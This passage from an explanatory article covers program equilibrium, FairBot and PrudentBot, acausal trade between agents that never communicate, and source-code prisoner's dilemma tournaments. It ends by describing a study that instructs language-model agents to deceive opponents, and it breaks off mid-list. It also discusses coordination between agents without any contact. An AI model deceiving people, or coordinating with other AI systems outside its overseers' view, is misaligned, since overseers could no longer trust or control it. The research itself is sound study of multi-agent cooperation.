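# Cooperating with a distribution of possible counterparts instead of one known opponent

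## What changes when the partner is known only by probability?

Several proofs in game theory show that two self-interested agents can cooperate in a single encounter if each can inspect how the other makes decisions. These proofs mostly concern one opponent whose decision procedure and payoffs are known. Many agents know less than this. An agent may have only probabilities for which partners exist, how they decide, what they want and what they can offer, and in the extreme case it never observes any partner. Research on what such an agent should do appears under several names, including program equilibrium, Bayesian games and acausal trade.

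### The prisoner's dilemma and programs that read each other

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by both cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

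A natural remedy is to promise "I will cooperate if you will," but such conditional promises don't always determine an outcome. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of two people planning a holiday. Suppose Ann will go if and only if Bob goes, and Bob will go if and only if Ann stays home. Then no pair of actions keeps both promises. If instead each will go if and only if the other goes, they can keep their promises either by both going or by both staying home.

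Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, avoided the circle by having players submit computer programs instead of actions. In this program game, each program receives the other's text as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The payoffs come from the table as before. The submitted programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own program.

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma compares its own text with the opponent's, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. However, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues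 (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium.

The exact-match program is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that one irrelevant comment in the code is enough to make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. This matters a great deal to an agent that has only probabilities over its counterpart, because nearly all of that probability will be on programs written differently from its own.

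*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents FairBot, a program that responds to its opponent's behaviour instead of its opponent's text. FairBot searches for a proof, in a standard formal system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the formal system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

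What happens when two FairBots meet is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they both cooperate. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove, of some claim, "if this claim has a proof, then it is true", then the system can also prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that both FairBots cooperate. If that claim has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate, so the claim is true. The system can prove this from the two programs' definitions, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The argument doesn't require the programs to have the same text, or even to be written in the same programming language.

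*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a version of FairBot that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain stops as soon as the ε case comes up (after 1/ε runs on average, so 20 runs if ε is 0.05). Each earlier run then copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate. Against a pure defector, the program still cooperates a fraction ε of the time. Both versions of FairBot also cooperate with programs that cooperate with everybody, though defecting would earn 3, one point more than cooperating. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to earn that extra point, which matters once the opponent comes from a mixed population.

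### Trade between agents that never meet

Acausal trade extends the idea to agents that cannot exchange programs or anything else. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* defines it as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even though they may have no way to communicate or affect each other and no direct evidence that the other exists.

In LessWrong's example, one agent's goal needs mainly time and another's needs mainly space. Suppose each agent is in a region rich in what the other needs, and a day's effort by either produces 1 unit of value for its own goal or 5 for the other's. Each gets 1 if both work for themselves and 5 if they work for each other. If only one helps, it gets nothing and the other gets 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma with larger stakes, and no reputation, retaliation or court can enforce the deal.

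According to LessWrong, cheating fails because each agent can predict the other well, including any last-minute change of mind, so an agent disposed to cheat will find that its partner has already declined to help. This argument is only as reliable as the predictions, and it assumes that each agent has a particular partner in mind whose behaviour it can work out. One commenter under the LessWrong post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* objected to this assumption in the usual two-agent stories, arguing that a real acausal trader knows nothing about its partner except what it can deduce from its model of the wider universe.

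Armstrong's series *Acausal trade* (2017) starts from a model closer to that situation, in which each of several separate rooms has some probability of containing an agent. Each agent acts only in its own room, where it can give up some utility to raise somebody else's. The agents never meet, are not sure the others exist, and may not know what the others value. LessWrong suggests that an agent in this position should spread its favours over possible partners and weight its effort by the probability that each exists.

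### Four things an agent may not know

Take the time agent again, sitting in its space-rich region and wondering whether to help. Its plan can go wrong in four ways.

- The partner may not exist. The effort then benefits nobody.
- The partner may exist but decide in the wrong way. It may defect whatever others do, or it may be unable to predict anyone, in which case its behaviour does not depend on what the time agent does.
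- The partner may want something else. A willing partner gains nothing from a favour that it does not value.
- The partner may have nothing to give. LessWrong notes that acausal trade, like ordinary trade, needs the weaker side to be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger.

Moderate doubts on all four points add up quickly. Suppose the trade succeeds only if all four go well, each independently with probability 0.7. The chance of a return is then about 0.24, and the expected return is about 1.2, barely more than the 1 unit the time agent gives up by helping. If each probability is 0.6, the expected return falls to 0.65 and the agent does better to work for itself.

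The four should be kept apart because the same evidence does not resolve all of them. Reading a program's code, for example, shows how it decides but may not show what its owner values. In some models the distinctions are less clear. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that when there are very many agents, doubt about whether the holders of some value system would cooperate has the same effect as believing that the system is rarer. But the paper gets this result under simplifying assumptions, notably that an agent's utility is the sum of what each other agent contributes, and that agents who do not cooperate act independently of those who do.

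Game theorists model private information with types, which Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. A player's type is everything private about it that matters to the game, such as its values and its available actions. The prior gives the probabilities over types before any player learns its own. Each player then learns its own type and updates the prior to get its posterior.

An agent's update on its own values can matter more than its prior. Suppose there are two agents, each either a time agent or a space agent. The prior probability is 3/8 that both are time agents, 3/8 that both are space agents, and 1/8 for each of the two mixed cases, so each agent is equally likely to be either type. If one agent learns that it is a time agent, two cases remain, with prior probabilities 3/8 and 1/8. The posterior probability that its counterpart is a space agent is therefore (1/8)/(3/8 + 1/8) = 1/4. The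 agent's own values are evidence that its counterpart shares them, and in this example a counterpart with the same values is no use as a trading partner. If all four cases had started at 1/4, the posterior would have stayed at 1/2.

Treutlein keeps the prior at 1/2 for each type and varies the posterior on the other type from 1/2 down to 0. At 0, each agent expects to find only copies of its own type, so no trade is possible. He also assumes that all players share one prior and know that they do, and says he is unsure how far the analysis breaks down without this assumption.

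### Seen, partly seen and unseen counterparts

So far, "uncertain about the partner" has covered two different situations. In a program game, a player may not know whom it will face when it chooses its program, but the program reads the opponent's program before acting. An acausal trader that observes nobody must take the same action whichever partner it has.

Suppose a share q of the population are conditional cooperators, which cooperate with those they expect to cooperate with them, and the rest always defect. A player submits FairBot without knowing which opponent it will meet. If FairBot and the conditional cooperators recognise each other, FairBot earns 2 against each conditional cooperator and 1 against each defector, for an average of 1 + q. Always defecting would earn only 1, because conditional cooperators would predict the defection and defect too. FairBot is therefore the better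 choice whenever q is above zero.

If the agent can't read its opponent but the conditional cooperators still predict it correctly, it has to choose one action for the whole population. Cooperating gets it 2 from the conditional cooperators and 0 from the defectors, an average of 2q, where q is the share of conditional cooperators. Defecting gets it 1 from everybody, so cooperating is better only if q is above one half. With q at 0.4, a program that reads its opponent earns 1.4, while an agent limited to one action earns 0.8 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. That agent does best to defect against everyone, including the conditional cooperators it would have cooperated with if it could identify them.

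This reasoning depends on the conditional cooperators still predicting the agent. If they can't predict it any better than it can predict them, and their actions are independent of its own, then defecting gains a point against every one of them and q no longer affects the decision. Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the standard solution for games with types, assumes this independence. Each type does the best it can given its beliefs about the others, and treats their actions as unaffected by its own. Duclaux and colleagues obtain the matching result for programs that receive no information about their opponents. Choosing such a program reduces to choosing an action, and the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those without randomised choices of program) are just the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

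Partners who can't observe each other can trade only if their actions depend on each other in some other way. Treutlein describes two candidates, mutual simulation and similarity between the agents' ways of deciding, which is the basis of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). He sees no principled line between them. He also proves that if the players' actions are independent, the only equilibria are Bayesian Nash equilibria, even for agents who treat their own choices as evidence about the choices of others.

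Recognition with errors lies between knowing exactly who the opponent is and knowing nothing about it. In the model of Duclaux and colleagues, a program receives a probability distribution over the programs that its opponent might be. It might cooperate whenever the probability that its opponent would cooperate with it is at least 60%. If that probability is 70%, the program cooperates, but it gets 0 if the opponent turns out to be a defector, so it lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

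The value of partial information about an opponent's program depends on whether that information tracks the program's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the pure equilibrium outcomes are the same as those of the original game, whatever else the players can learn about each other's programs. Testing an opponent on sample inputs has this problem, because a program can pass every test and still defect on an untested input.

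The sections below follow this order, from full observation of the partner to none. They first cover programs that read every opponent they meet, then faulty recognition, then players who show their commitments but keep their values private, and finally partners whom no one ever observes.

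## Why does the best program for a mixed population differ from the best reply to one opponent?

A player who can see its opponent's type before acting usually has no need to weigh one type against another. Suppose each type plays in a fixed way. The player's strategy is then a list with one action for each type. If p(t) is the probability of meeting type t, and u(a, t) is the payoff from taking action a against that type, the strategy s has an expected payoff of

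Σ p(t) × u(s(t), t), summed over all types.

Each action on the list appears in only one term of the sum, so the player can find the best overall strategy by picking the best reply to each type separately. The probabilities don't affect these choices. If defecting is the best reply to some type, it stays the best reply whether that type makes up 90% of the population or 1%.

A program game looks similar, because a program reads its opponent before acting and can treat each opponent differently. But the opponent reads the program too, and it reads all of it, including the parts that deal with other opponents. If r(t, s) is the action that opponent t takes after reading program s, the expected payoff becomes

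Σ p(t) × u(s(t), r(t, s)).

The whole program s now appears in every term, so changing how it treats one opponent can change what it gets from all the others.

This problem does not arise when the population contains only programs that always cooperate, programs that always defect, and FairBot. The first two ignore their opponent's code, and FairBot responds only to what it can prove about how its opponent treats it, so a designer can decide how to treat each one separately. This is no longer possible once the population includes programs that look at how their opponent treats other programs.

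### A population of four kinds of program

Consider a population with four kinds of program, whose shares add up to 1.

- CooperateBots (share c) cooperate with everybody.
- Testers (share j) cooperate only with programs that would cooperate with CooperateBot. A tester runs its opponent's program against CooperateBot and copies the result. The organiser of a 2013 programming tournament gave a program of this kind as the sample entry in the rules.
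- FairBots (share f) cooperate if they can prove that the opponent cooperates with them.
- DefectBots (share d) defect against everybody.

A player must submit one program without knowing which of these it will meet. The table lists what three candidates earn.

| Submitted program | Against CooperateBot | Against a tester | Against FairBot | Against DefectBot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
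| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2c + 2j + 2f + d |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3c + j + 2f + d |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3c + j + f + d |

FairBot proves that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 2. A tester runs FairBot against CooperateBot, finds that FairBot cooperates, and so cooperates with FairBot. FairBot can prove that the tester will cooperate by working through the same steps, so it also cooperates and gets 2. By Löb's theorem, it gets 2 against other FairBots. It gets 1 against DefectBot.

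PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent both cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3, one more than it would get by cooperating. But this defection hurts PrudentBot against a tester that runs it against CooperateBot, because the tester finds the defection and defects too. PrudentBot then cannot prove that the tester cooperates, so both defect and get 1. PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, and the exact definition below explains why. Against DefectBot, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.

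DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 1 from all the others, since neither testers nor FairBots cooperate with it.

PrudentBot's average minus FairBot's is c − j, so PrudentBot does better exactly when CooperateBots outnumber testers. With general payoffs, PrudentBot gains T − R over FairBot from each CooperateBot and loses R − P to each tester, so it does better when c(T − R) is greater than j(R − P). The shares of FairBots and DefectBots don't affect the comparison because PrudentBot and FairBot earn the same from them.

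When c = 0.3, j = 0.1, f = 0.4 and d = 0.2, FairBot averages 1.8, PrudentBot 2.0 and DefectBot 1.6. If c and j are swapped, FairBot still averages 1.8, but PrudentBot falls to 1.6 and DefectBot to 1.2. The population contains the same programs as before, and every submitted program can still read whichever one it meets. Only the proportions have changed, which would not affect the choice in an ordinary game with visible types.

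Choosing the best reply to each of the four opponents separately would earn even more. Against CooperateBot alone, the best reply is to defect for 3. Against a tester alone, it is a program that defects against the tester for 3 but would cooperate with CooperateBot, which it never meets. A program can earn at most 2 against FairBot and 1 against DefectBot. Together these replies would average 3c + 3j + 2f + d, which is 2.2 in both populations. No single program can combine them, because it must cooperate with CooperateBot to get the tester's cooperation, and doing so earns 2 against CooperateBot instead of 3.

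That leaves two strategies that could do best. PrudentBot averages 3c + j + 2f + d. An opportunist that cooperates with CooperateBot and FairBot but defects against testers and DefectBots averages 2c + 3j + 2f + d. A program could do this by keeping a list of the texts it expects to meet. The opportunist averages 1.9 in the original population, less than PrudentBot's 2.0, but 2.1 when c and j are swapped, the highest of any program. PrudentBot is better only if c is more than twice j. FairBot is never the best program here as long as there are any CooperateBots or testers, though it is a best reply to FairBot and to DefectBot.

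### What PrudentBot does

Barasz and colleagues define PrudentBot with two conditions. It cooperates with an opponent if both of these hold, and otherwise defects:

- Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

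PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to prove that a program like FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. This requires proving that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including false ones about DefectBot. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. Barasz and colleagues note that if PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it could not cooperate with itself.

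Like FairBot, and for the same reason, PrudentBot is provably unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. It defects against CooperateBot because it requires a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and CooperateBot does not. FairBot meets this requirement, which leaves only the condition that PrudentBot shares with FairBot, a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem therefore gives mutual cooperation between PrudentBot and FairBot, as it does between two FairBots. Two PrudentBots cooperate by the same argument, because PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

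PrudentBot must consider how its opponent treats a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove this for modal agents, programs that act only on what they can prove about an opponent's behaviour towards themselves and towards simpler modal agents. Suppose a modal agent considers only how the opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return, and CooperateBot provably cooperates too. The agent has the same information about both, so it must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

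PrudentBot and the tester both check how a program plays against a third program. A program loses no points by meeting PrudentBot's condition, because defecting is already the best reply to DefectBot. Meeting the tester's condition means giving up a point against every CooperateBot, so the tester's share of the population matters.

All this assumes unlimited proof searches. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that two FairBots still cooperate when the length of proofs is limited, if the limit is high enough. They leave open whether PrudentBot has a version with limited proofs. Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to the condition about DefectBot. PrudentBot would have to prove, within its own limit, that another program's search up to a similar limit fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof is short enough. PrudentBot's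 scores above are therefore for an idealised version with unlimited proof searches.

### Which opponents are common?

In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues defend defecting against CooperateBot, though it may seem unkind and some readers will prefer FairBot's behaviour. They give the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make the person seriously ill, but almost certainly won't. This can be described as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay it. They argue that almost anything that behaves as if it had goals could count as a CooperateBot under some description, and that people take advantage of such things all the time without qualms. They accept that the case would be different if the virus could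 predict its host, or if the host cared about the virus.

If this is the right way to count, c is large and PrudentBot has the advantage. But the argument is about things that don't read anyone's program. It applies much less to a population of programs that people wrote for this game, because someone may well write a tester but has little reason to write a CooperateBot.

The shares may also change in response to the programs present. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of existence, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. The four-program population supports this, and PrudentBot loses its advantage as the CooperateBots disappear. CooperateBots and testers earn the same from everyone except DefectBots and PrudentBots, from whom a CooperateBot gets 0 and a tester gets 1. With a share p of PrudentBots added, testers therefore outscore CooperateBots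 by d + p. If higher-scoring programs become more common, c keeps falling relative to j. PrudentBot has the highest score of the five programs as long as c is above j, but FairBot overtakes it once c drops below j.

### No program is best against every population

Barasz and colleagues show that no program does best in every population. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X then gets at most 1 against this opponent, while any other program can get 3 by defecting.

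That opponent defects against a particular text, but similar opponents exist even among modal agents, which respond to behaviour. For any two modal agents that don't always act alike, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. For example, TrollBot cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot, which is behaviour that PrudentBot punishes.

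JustBot cooperates with any program that it can prove cooperates with FairBot. A program can exploit JustBot by cooperating only with the exact text of FairBot and defecting against everything else. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot and FairBot behave the same way and modal agents cannot tell them apart. A modal agent can therefore get no more than 2 from JustBot, while a program that compares texts can get 3, so the best program depends on which programs the rules allow.

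A program may also fail to predict an opponent because its axioms are too weak to prove what the opponent will do. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of FairBots whose cooperation can be proved only with stronger and stronger axioms. They claim, though they only sketch the proof, that a modal agent that defects against DefectBot won't reach mutual cooperation with any member beyond some point in the series. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so it gets 1 against these later FairBots when both could have had 2.

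Barasz and colleagues don't rule out a weaker but still useful standard of optimality. They also think PrudentBot is good enough in practice, because nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot or a JustBot that arose naturally. This is an assumption about the population, and the tester is some evidence against it, because it resembles JustBot, with CooperateBot in place of FairBot, and somebody wrote it as an ordinary example of a valid entry.

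These results rule out a program that is best without any assumption about the opponents. They are less of a problem for a player who has probabilities over opponents and a finite list of programs to choose from. The player can calculate each program's payoff against each opponent, weight it by that opponent's probability, and submit the program with the highest average. A TrollBot with a probability of one in a million will then have almost no effect on the choice.

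### Why protection from exploitation is not enough

FairBot, PrudentBot and DefectBot are all unexploitable, but their average payoffs in the original population were 1.8, 2.0 and 1.6. An unexploitable program never gets S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, but it may still get 1 against many opponents where a different program would get 2 or 3.

An exploitable program can do as well as FairBot. In the four-program population, a tester earns 2 from every program except DefectBot, so it has the same average as FairBot. The opportunist described above would exploit the tester, but this weakness doesn't lower its average if the population contains no opportunists.

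In some populations, an exploitable program scores higher on average than every unexploitable one. Suppose a share t of the population are TrollBots and the rest are DefectBots. An unexploitable program must defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against it, and it can't average more than 1. A program that cooperates with DefectBot and defects against TrollBot gets 0 from the DefectBots and 3 from the TrollBots. Its average is 3t, or 1.5 if half the population are TrollBots. This is an odd population, but it shows that requiring a program to be unexploitable can lower its average payoff.

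Duclaux and colleagues give a less contrived example of exploitable programs surviving. They worked out all the pairings among eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, a FairBot with limited proofs, and one program that acts as a tester would in every pairing. Their payoffs were T=3, R=2, P=0 and S=−1. They then started from random mixtures and let the programs with higher scores spread. Every run ended in full cooperation, and in most of them FairBot survived alongside CooperateBot and the tester. (Two of the pairings depend on an open question about proof lengths. With the opposite answer, 95.9% of runs still ended in full cooperation.)

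The exploitable programs can persist in equilibrium only alongside FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues found that each player gives FairBot a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium. This minimum follows from the payoffs of two other programs. DefectBot earns 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from testers and FairBots, so it can't beat the cooperators' score of 2 if CooperateBot's probability, c, is at most 2/3. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, exploits testers, and gets 0 from FairBot. It earns 2c + 3j, where j is the testers' probability, and this is at most 2 if there are no more than two testers for every FairBot. When c is at its maximum of 2/3, testers and FairBots share the remaining third, and FairBots must make up at least a third of that, or 1/9 of the total.

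The eight programs don't include PrudentBot. With these payoffs R − P is twice T − R, so a PrudentBot that behaved like the idealised version would outscore the cooperators wherever c was more than twice j. An equilibrium among a fixed list of programs may not hold once another program is added.

### Cliques, and FairBots of different makes

Tennenholtz's exact-match program, which cooperates only with copies of itself, is also unexploitable. How well it does depends on how many versions of it there are. Suppose a population consists of k versions in equal numbers, each with a slightly different text. A member meets its own version with probability 1/k and gets R, and otherwise gets P. Its average is

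P + (R − P)/k.

With the usual payoffs, the average is 1.5 for two versions and 1.1 for ten. As the number of versions grows, the average approaches what everyone would get by always defecting, even though every program in the population was meant to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues compare such a population to an "all-out war between incompatible cliques".

LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Howard and McAfee, who first proposed the idea, wrote their exact-match programs in different languages: Howard used BASIC, and McAfee used a formula in recursion theory. Given a suitable interpreter, the two programs would have defected against each other. If the cliques are of unequal size, a clique with share s averages P + (R − P)s, so the largest is the best one to join. But a designer can join only by knowing the exact text in advance. Letting a program accept a list of other texts doesn't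 help much, because the designers of any two programs that are to cooperate must still have anticipated each other.

FairBots don't need to agree on a text, and Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that they don't even need to work in the same way. He considers four programs:

- The proof-based FairBot.
- A variant that looks for a proof of a weaker claim, that if it cooperates then the opponent will too.
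- The simulating FairBot, with its small probability ε of cooperating outright.
- PrudentBot, with a slight change to allow for opponents that act at random.

Any two of these programs cooperate with each other, and neither player can gain by switching to another program. The exact-match program does not cooperate with any of them.

FairBot and the simulating FairBot can cooperate despite their different methods. If there is a proof that the simulator cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates, and the simulator then copies FairBot and cooperates too. So if there is a proof that the simulator cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so FairBot cooperates with the simulator much as it would with a copy of itself.

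In the population calculations above, all these kinds of FairBot can therefore count towards the single share f, at least against the programs considered there. The simulator does need a small enough ε. Always defecting against it earns 3ε + (1 − ε), which stays at or below the 2 points for cooperating only if ε is at most 1/2. (Oesterheld uses slightly different payoffs, for which the limit is 2/3.)

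PrudentBot needed a change because the simulator cooperates with DefectBot a fraction ε of the time. Oesterheld's version cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot with a probability of at least θ. It cooperates with the simulator if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and the simulator cooperates only a fraction ε of the time. With ε at 0.05, PrudentBot earns 2 against the simulator if θ is 0.95, but only 1.1 if θ is 1.

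## What happened when people entered such programs in tournaments?

In 2013 Alex Mennen organised a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's source code. Each entrant wrote a single function in Scheme, a programming language that makes it easy for one program to run or analyse another. The function received its opponent's code and had ten seconds to return "C" or "D". Each program played every other entry once, with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if the program had defected. The entry with the highest total won half a bitcoin.

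The top three of the 21 entries scored 39, 38 and 36. All three ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. The winner defected with a probability of about 80%, and the other two with a probability of 50%.

### How much of the 2013 result was luck

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes the result as a sign that the attempts to analyse other programs failed thoroughly. A single run is weak evidence for this, because the programs in second and third place worked the same way but finished two points apart, and three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a participant ran the same 21 programs another 100 times, the original winner came third on average, and the other two random programs came sixth and seventh.

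Defecting always adds 1 point and an opponent's cooperation always adds 2, so a program's total is its number of defections plus twice the number of opponents that cooperate with it.

| Program | Tournament score | Average over 100 runs | Own defections | Opponents that cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated only with CooperateBots | 33 | 37.1 | 17 | 10.0 |
| Defected against everyone | 34 | 36.2 | 20 | 8.1 |
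| Random, 80% defection (the winner) | 39 | 35.0 | 16 | 9.5 |
| Random, 50% defection (second and third) | 38 and 36 | 32.0 and 32.5 | 10 | 11.0 and 11.2 |
| The three CooperateBots | 24 to 28 | 26.1 | 0 | 13.0 |

The last two columns are averages per run of 20 games. They follow from the average scores if the first two programs behaved in the reruns as they did in the tournament.

Acting at random attracted some cooperation, probably because many entries ran their opponent's code and based their choice on the result. A random program may cooperate in that trial and then defect in the real game. The 50% programs got about three more opponents to cooperate than the program that always defected did. This gained them 6 points, but defecting only half the time lost them 10, so randomness lowered their scores on average. The winner was lucky to defect in 19 of its 20 tournament games.

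The program with the best average closely resembles the opportunist from the four-program example. It cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against everyone else. Its author hoped this would get testers to cooperate, and at least one entrant had announced a tester beforehand. Cooperating with the CooperateBots lost it 3 points, but seems to have led about two more programs to cooperate than constant defection did, which gained it 4 points.

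The program that defected against everyone was designed to cooperate with opponents that properly simulated it. Its author expected many such opponents, but no opponent passed the program's check.

Other entrants misjudged the field too. One person coded many of the strategies that people were discussing before the deadline, found that a CooperateBot did well against them, and submitted one. But another participant pointed out that the strategies discussed were a biased sample of the entries, because anyone planning to exploit CooperateBots had good reason to keep quiet about it.

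Participants suggested further explanations, which remain unconfirmed. People who wrote elaborate programs may have prepared for each other and neglected the simple ones. Many people may also have lacked the time or the knowledge of Scheme to write what they had in mind. There is some direct evidence of programming trouble, since one entry crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself ran other code. Several people expected random programs to do badly in a rematch because entrants would now check for them, but the next tournament used a different game.

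### The 2014 tournament

In 2014, eleven programs played an iterated prisoner's dilemma, with 100 turns per match and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They could simulate their opponents before each move. After every program had played every other, roughly the lower-scoring half dropped out and the rest played again. This repeated until one program was left or the survivors were tied. The organiser ran the whole tournament 1,000 times.

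Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Because everyone knew a match lasted 100 turns, an opponent could defect on turn 100 and gain 2 points without being punished. A program that simulates future turns can punish this defection in advance. From turn 98, it checks whether its opponent would defect on either of the last two turns, and if so it defects immediately. It also defects for the rest of the match after any actual defection. One participant showed that an opponent can then do no better than cooperate on all 100 turns. Defecting on turn 98, for example, gains 2 points but loses 2 on each of the remaining two turns.

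The three most successful programs used versions of this idea. They simulated their opponents to find out whether defection would be punished, then cooperated if so and defected if not. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot each won or shared first place in 968 of the 1,000 runs, and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot shared it in 963. In those 963 runs all three tied, because they cooperated with each other throughout and scored 300 points in each match.

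Simulating opponents was not enough to do well. Pip, the most elaborate entry at almost 500 lines, used simulations to sort opponents into types and then searched for the best sequence of moves, but it never survived the first round. DavidMonRoBot used a simpler strategy. It first tested whether its opponent was simulating anyone by matching it against a program that never finishes. If the opponent still answered in time, DavidMonRoBot looked a few turns ahead for the most profitable moves. It played tit-for-tat against opponents that did simulate.

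TatForTit won the remaining 32 runs. In these runs, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot was eliminated early, leaving TatForTit with CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot. TatForTit defected against CheeseBot on turn 98 and won their match 298 to 293. It defected against DavidMonRoBot on turn 99 and won 300 to 295. Full cooperation would have given every player 300, so TatForTit lost 2 points against CheeseBot and gained none against DavidMonRoBot. But its defections lowered their scores by 7 and 5 points, and so it won the tournament.

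### Why winning is a different aim from scoring well

Caspar Oesterheld explains in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that if a tournament rewards rank, an entrant can gain by lowering a rival's score. Suppose a player occasionally has the chance to secretly reduce its opponent's score by 100 points without affecting its own. A player that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to do this, but one that wants to finish first does, and may even give up a few of its own points for the chance.

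Ranking also favors risky strategies. Oesterheld compares a strategy that always scores 90 and finishes between tenth and twentieth with one that has a tenth of a chance of scoring 100 and winning, and otherwise scores 0. The reliable strategy has a much higher expected score, but only the risky one could win a prize for first place. This may have mattered in 2013, when the prize went to the top score in a single run.

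The principled alternative is to pay entrants in proportion to the points they earn, but Oesterheld considers this impractical, partly because it pays people just for entering. Mennen paid only the top-ranked entry. Oesterheld did the same in a small open-prompt tournament he ran, where entrants submitted prompts for a language model instead of programs. He now suggests splitting the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group, and the organiser ranks it only within its own, so hurting an opponent can't improve its rank. But each program meets only about half as many opponents, which makes its score a less reliable estimate of how good it is.

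Oesterheld guesses that spite mattered little in the simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, because programs had few ways to harm others without losing much themselves. The 2013 tournament did offer such a way. The program with the best average waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it more than once would exceed the ten-second limit and get 0 instead of 1. Its author explained that this lowered other people's scores without lowering the program's own. The harm was at most one point a game, which fits Oesterheld's guess. But he also notes that only rank matters in a contest between two players, and TatForTit's wins came after elimination had reduced the field to three and then two.

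The final standings can therefore be misleading for an agent that wants as much as possible for itself. TatForTit beat DavidMonRoBot in their match, but such an agent has no reason to prefer a 300–295 win to a 300–300 draw unless it also cares about rank.

### Language models as authors and readers

Many of the 2013 entrants struggled to write a program that could work out what another would do. Language models can now attempt both to write programs and to predict what other programs will do by reading them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested the models' predictions with a ten-round version of the tester's check. They asked the models whether each of 239 human-written strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against a program that always cooperates.

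OpenAI's o4-mini did best, judging 88.0% of the programs correctly after the researchers removed comments and replaced the class names, and 84.2% after they scrambled every name in the code. The models were less accurate on programs that use randomness, which also caused trouble in 2013. Newer models may well do better.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. There were three types of agent:

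- Payoff maximisers had instructions only to score as much as possible.
- Cooperative maximisers had instructions to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone.
- Deceptive maximisers had instructions to mislead their opponents where it helped.

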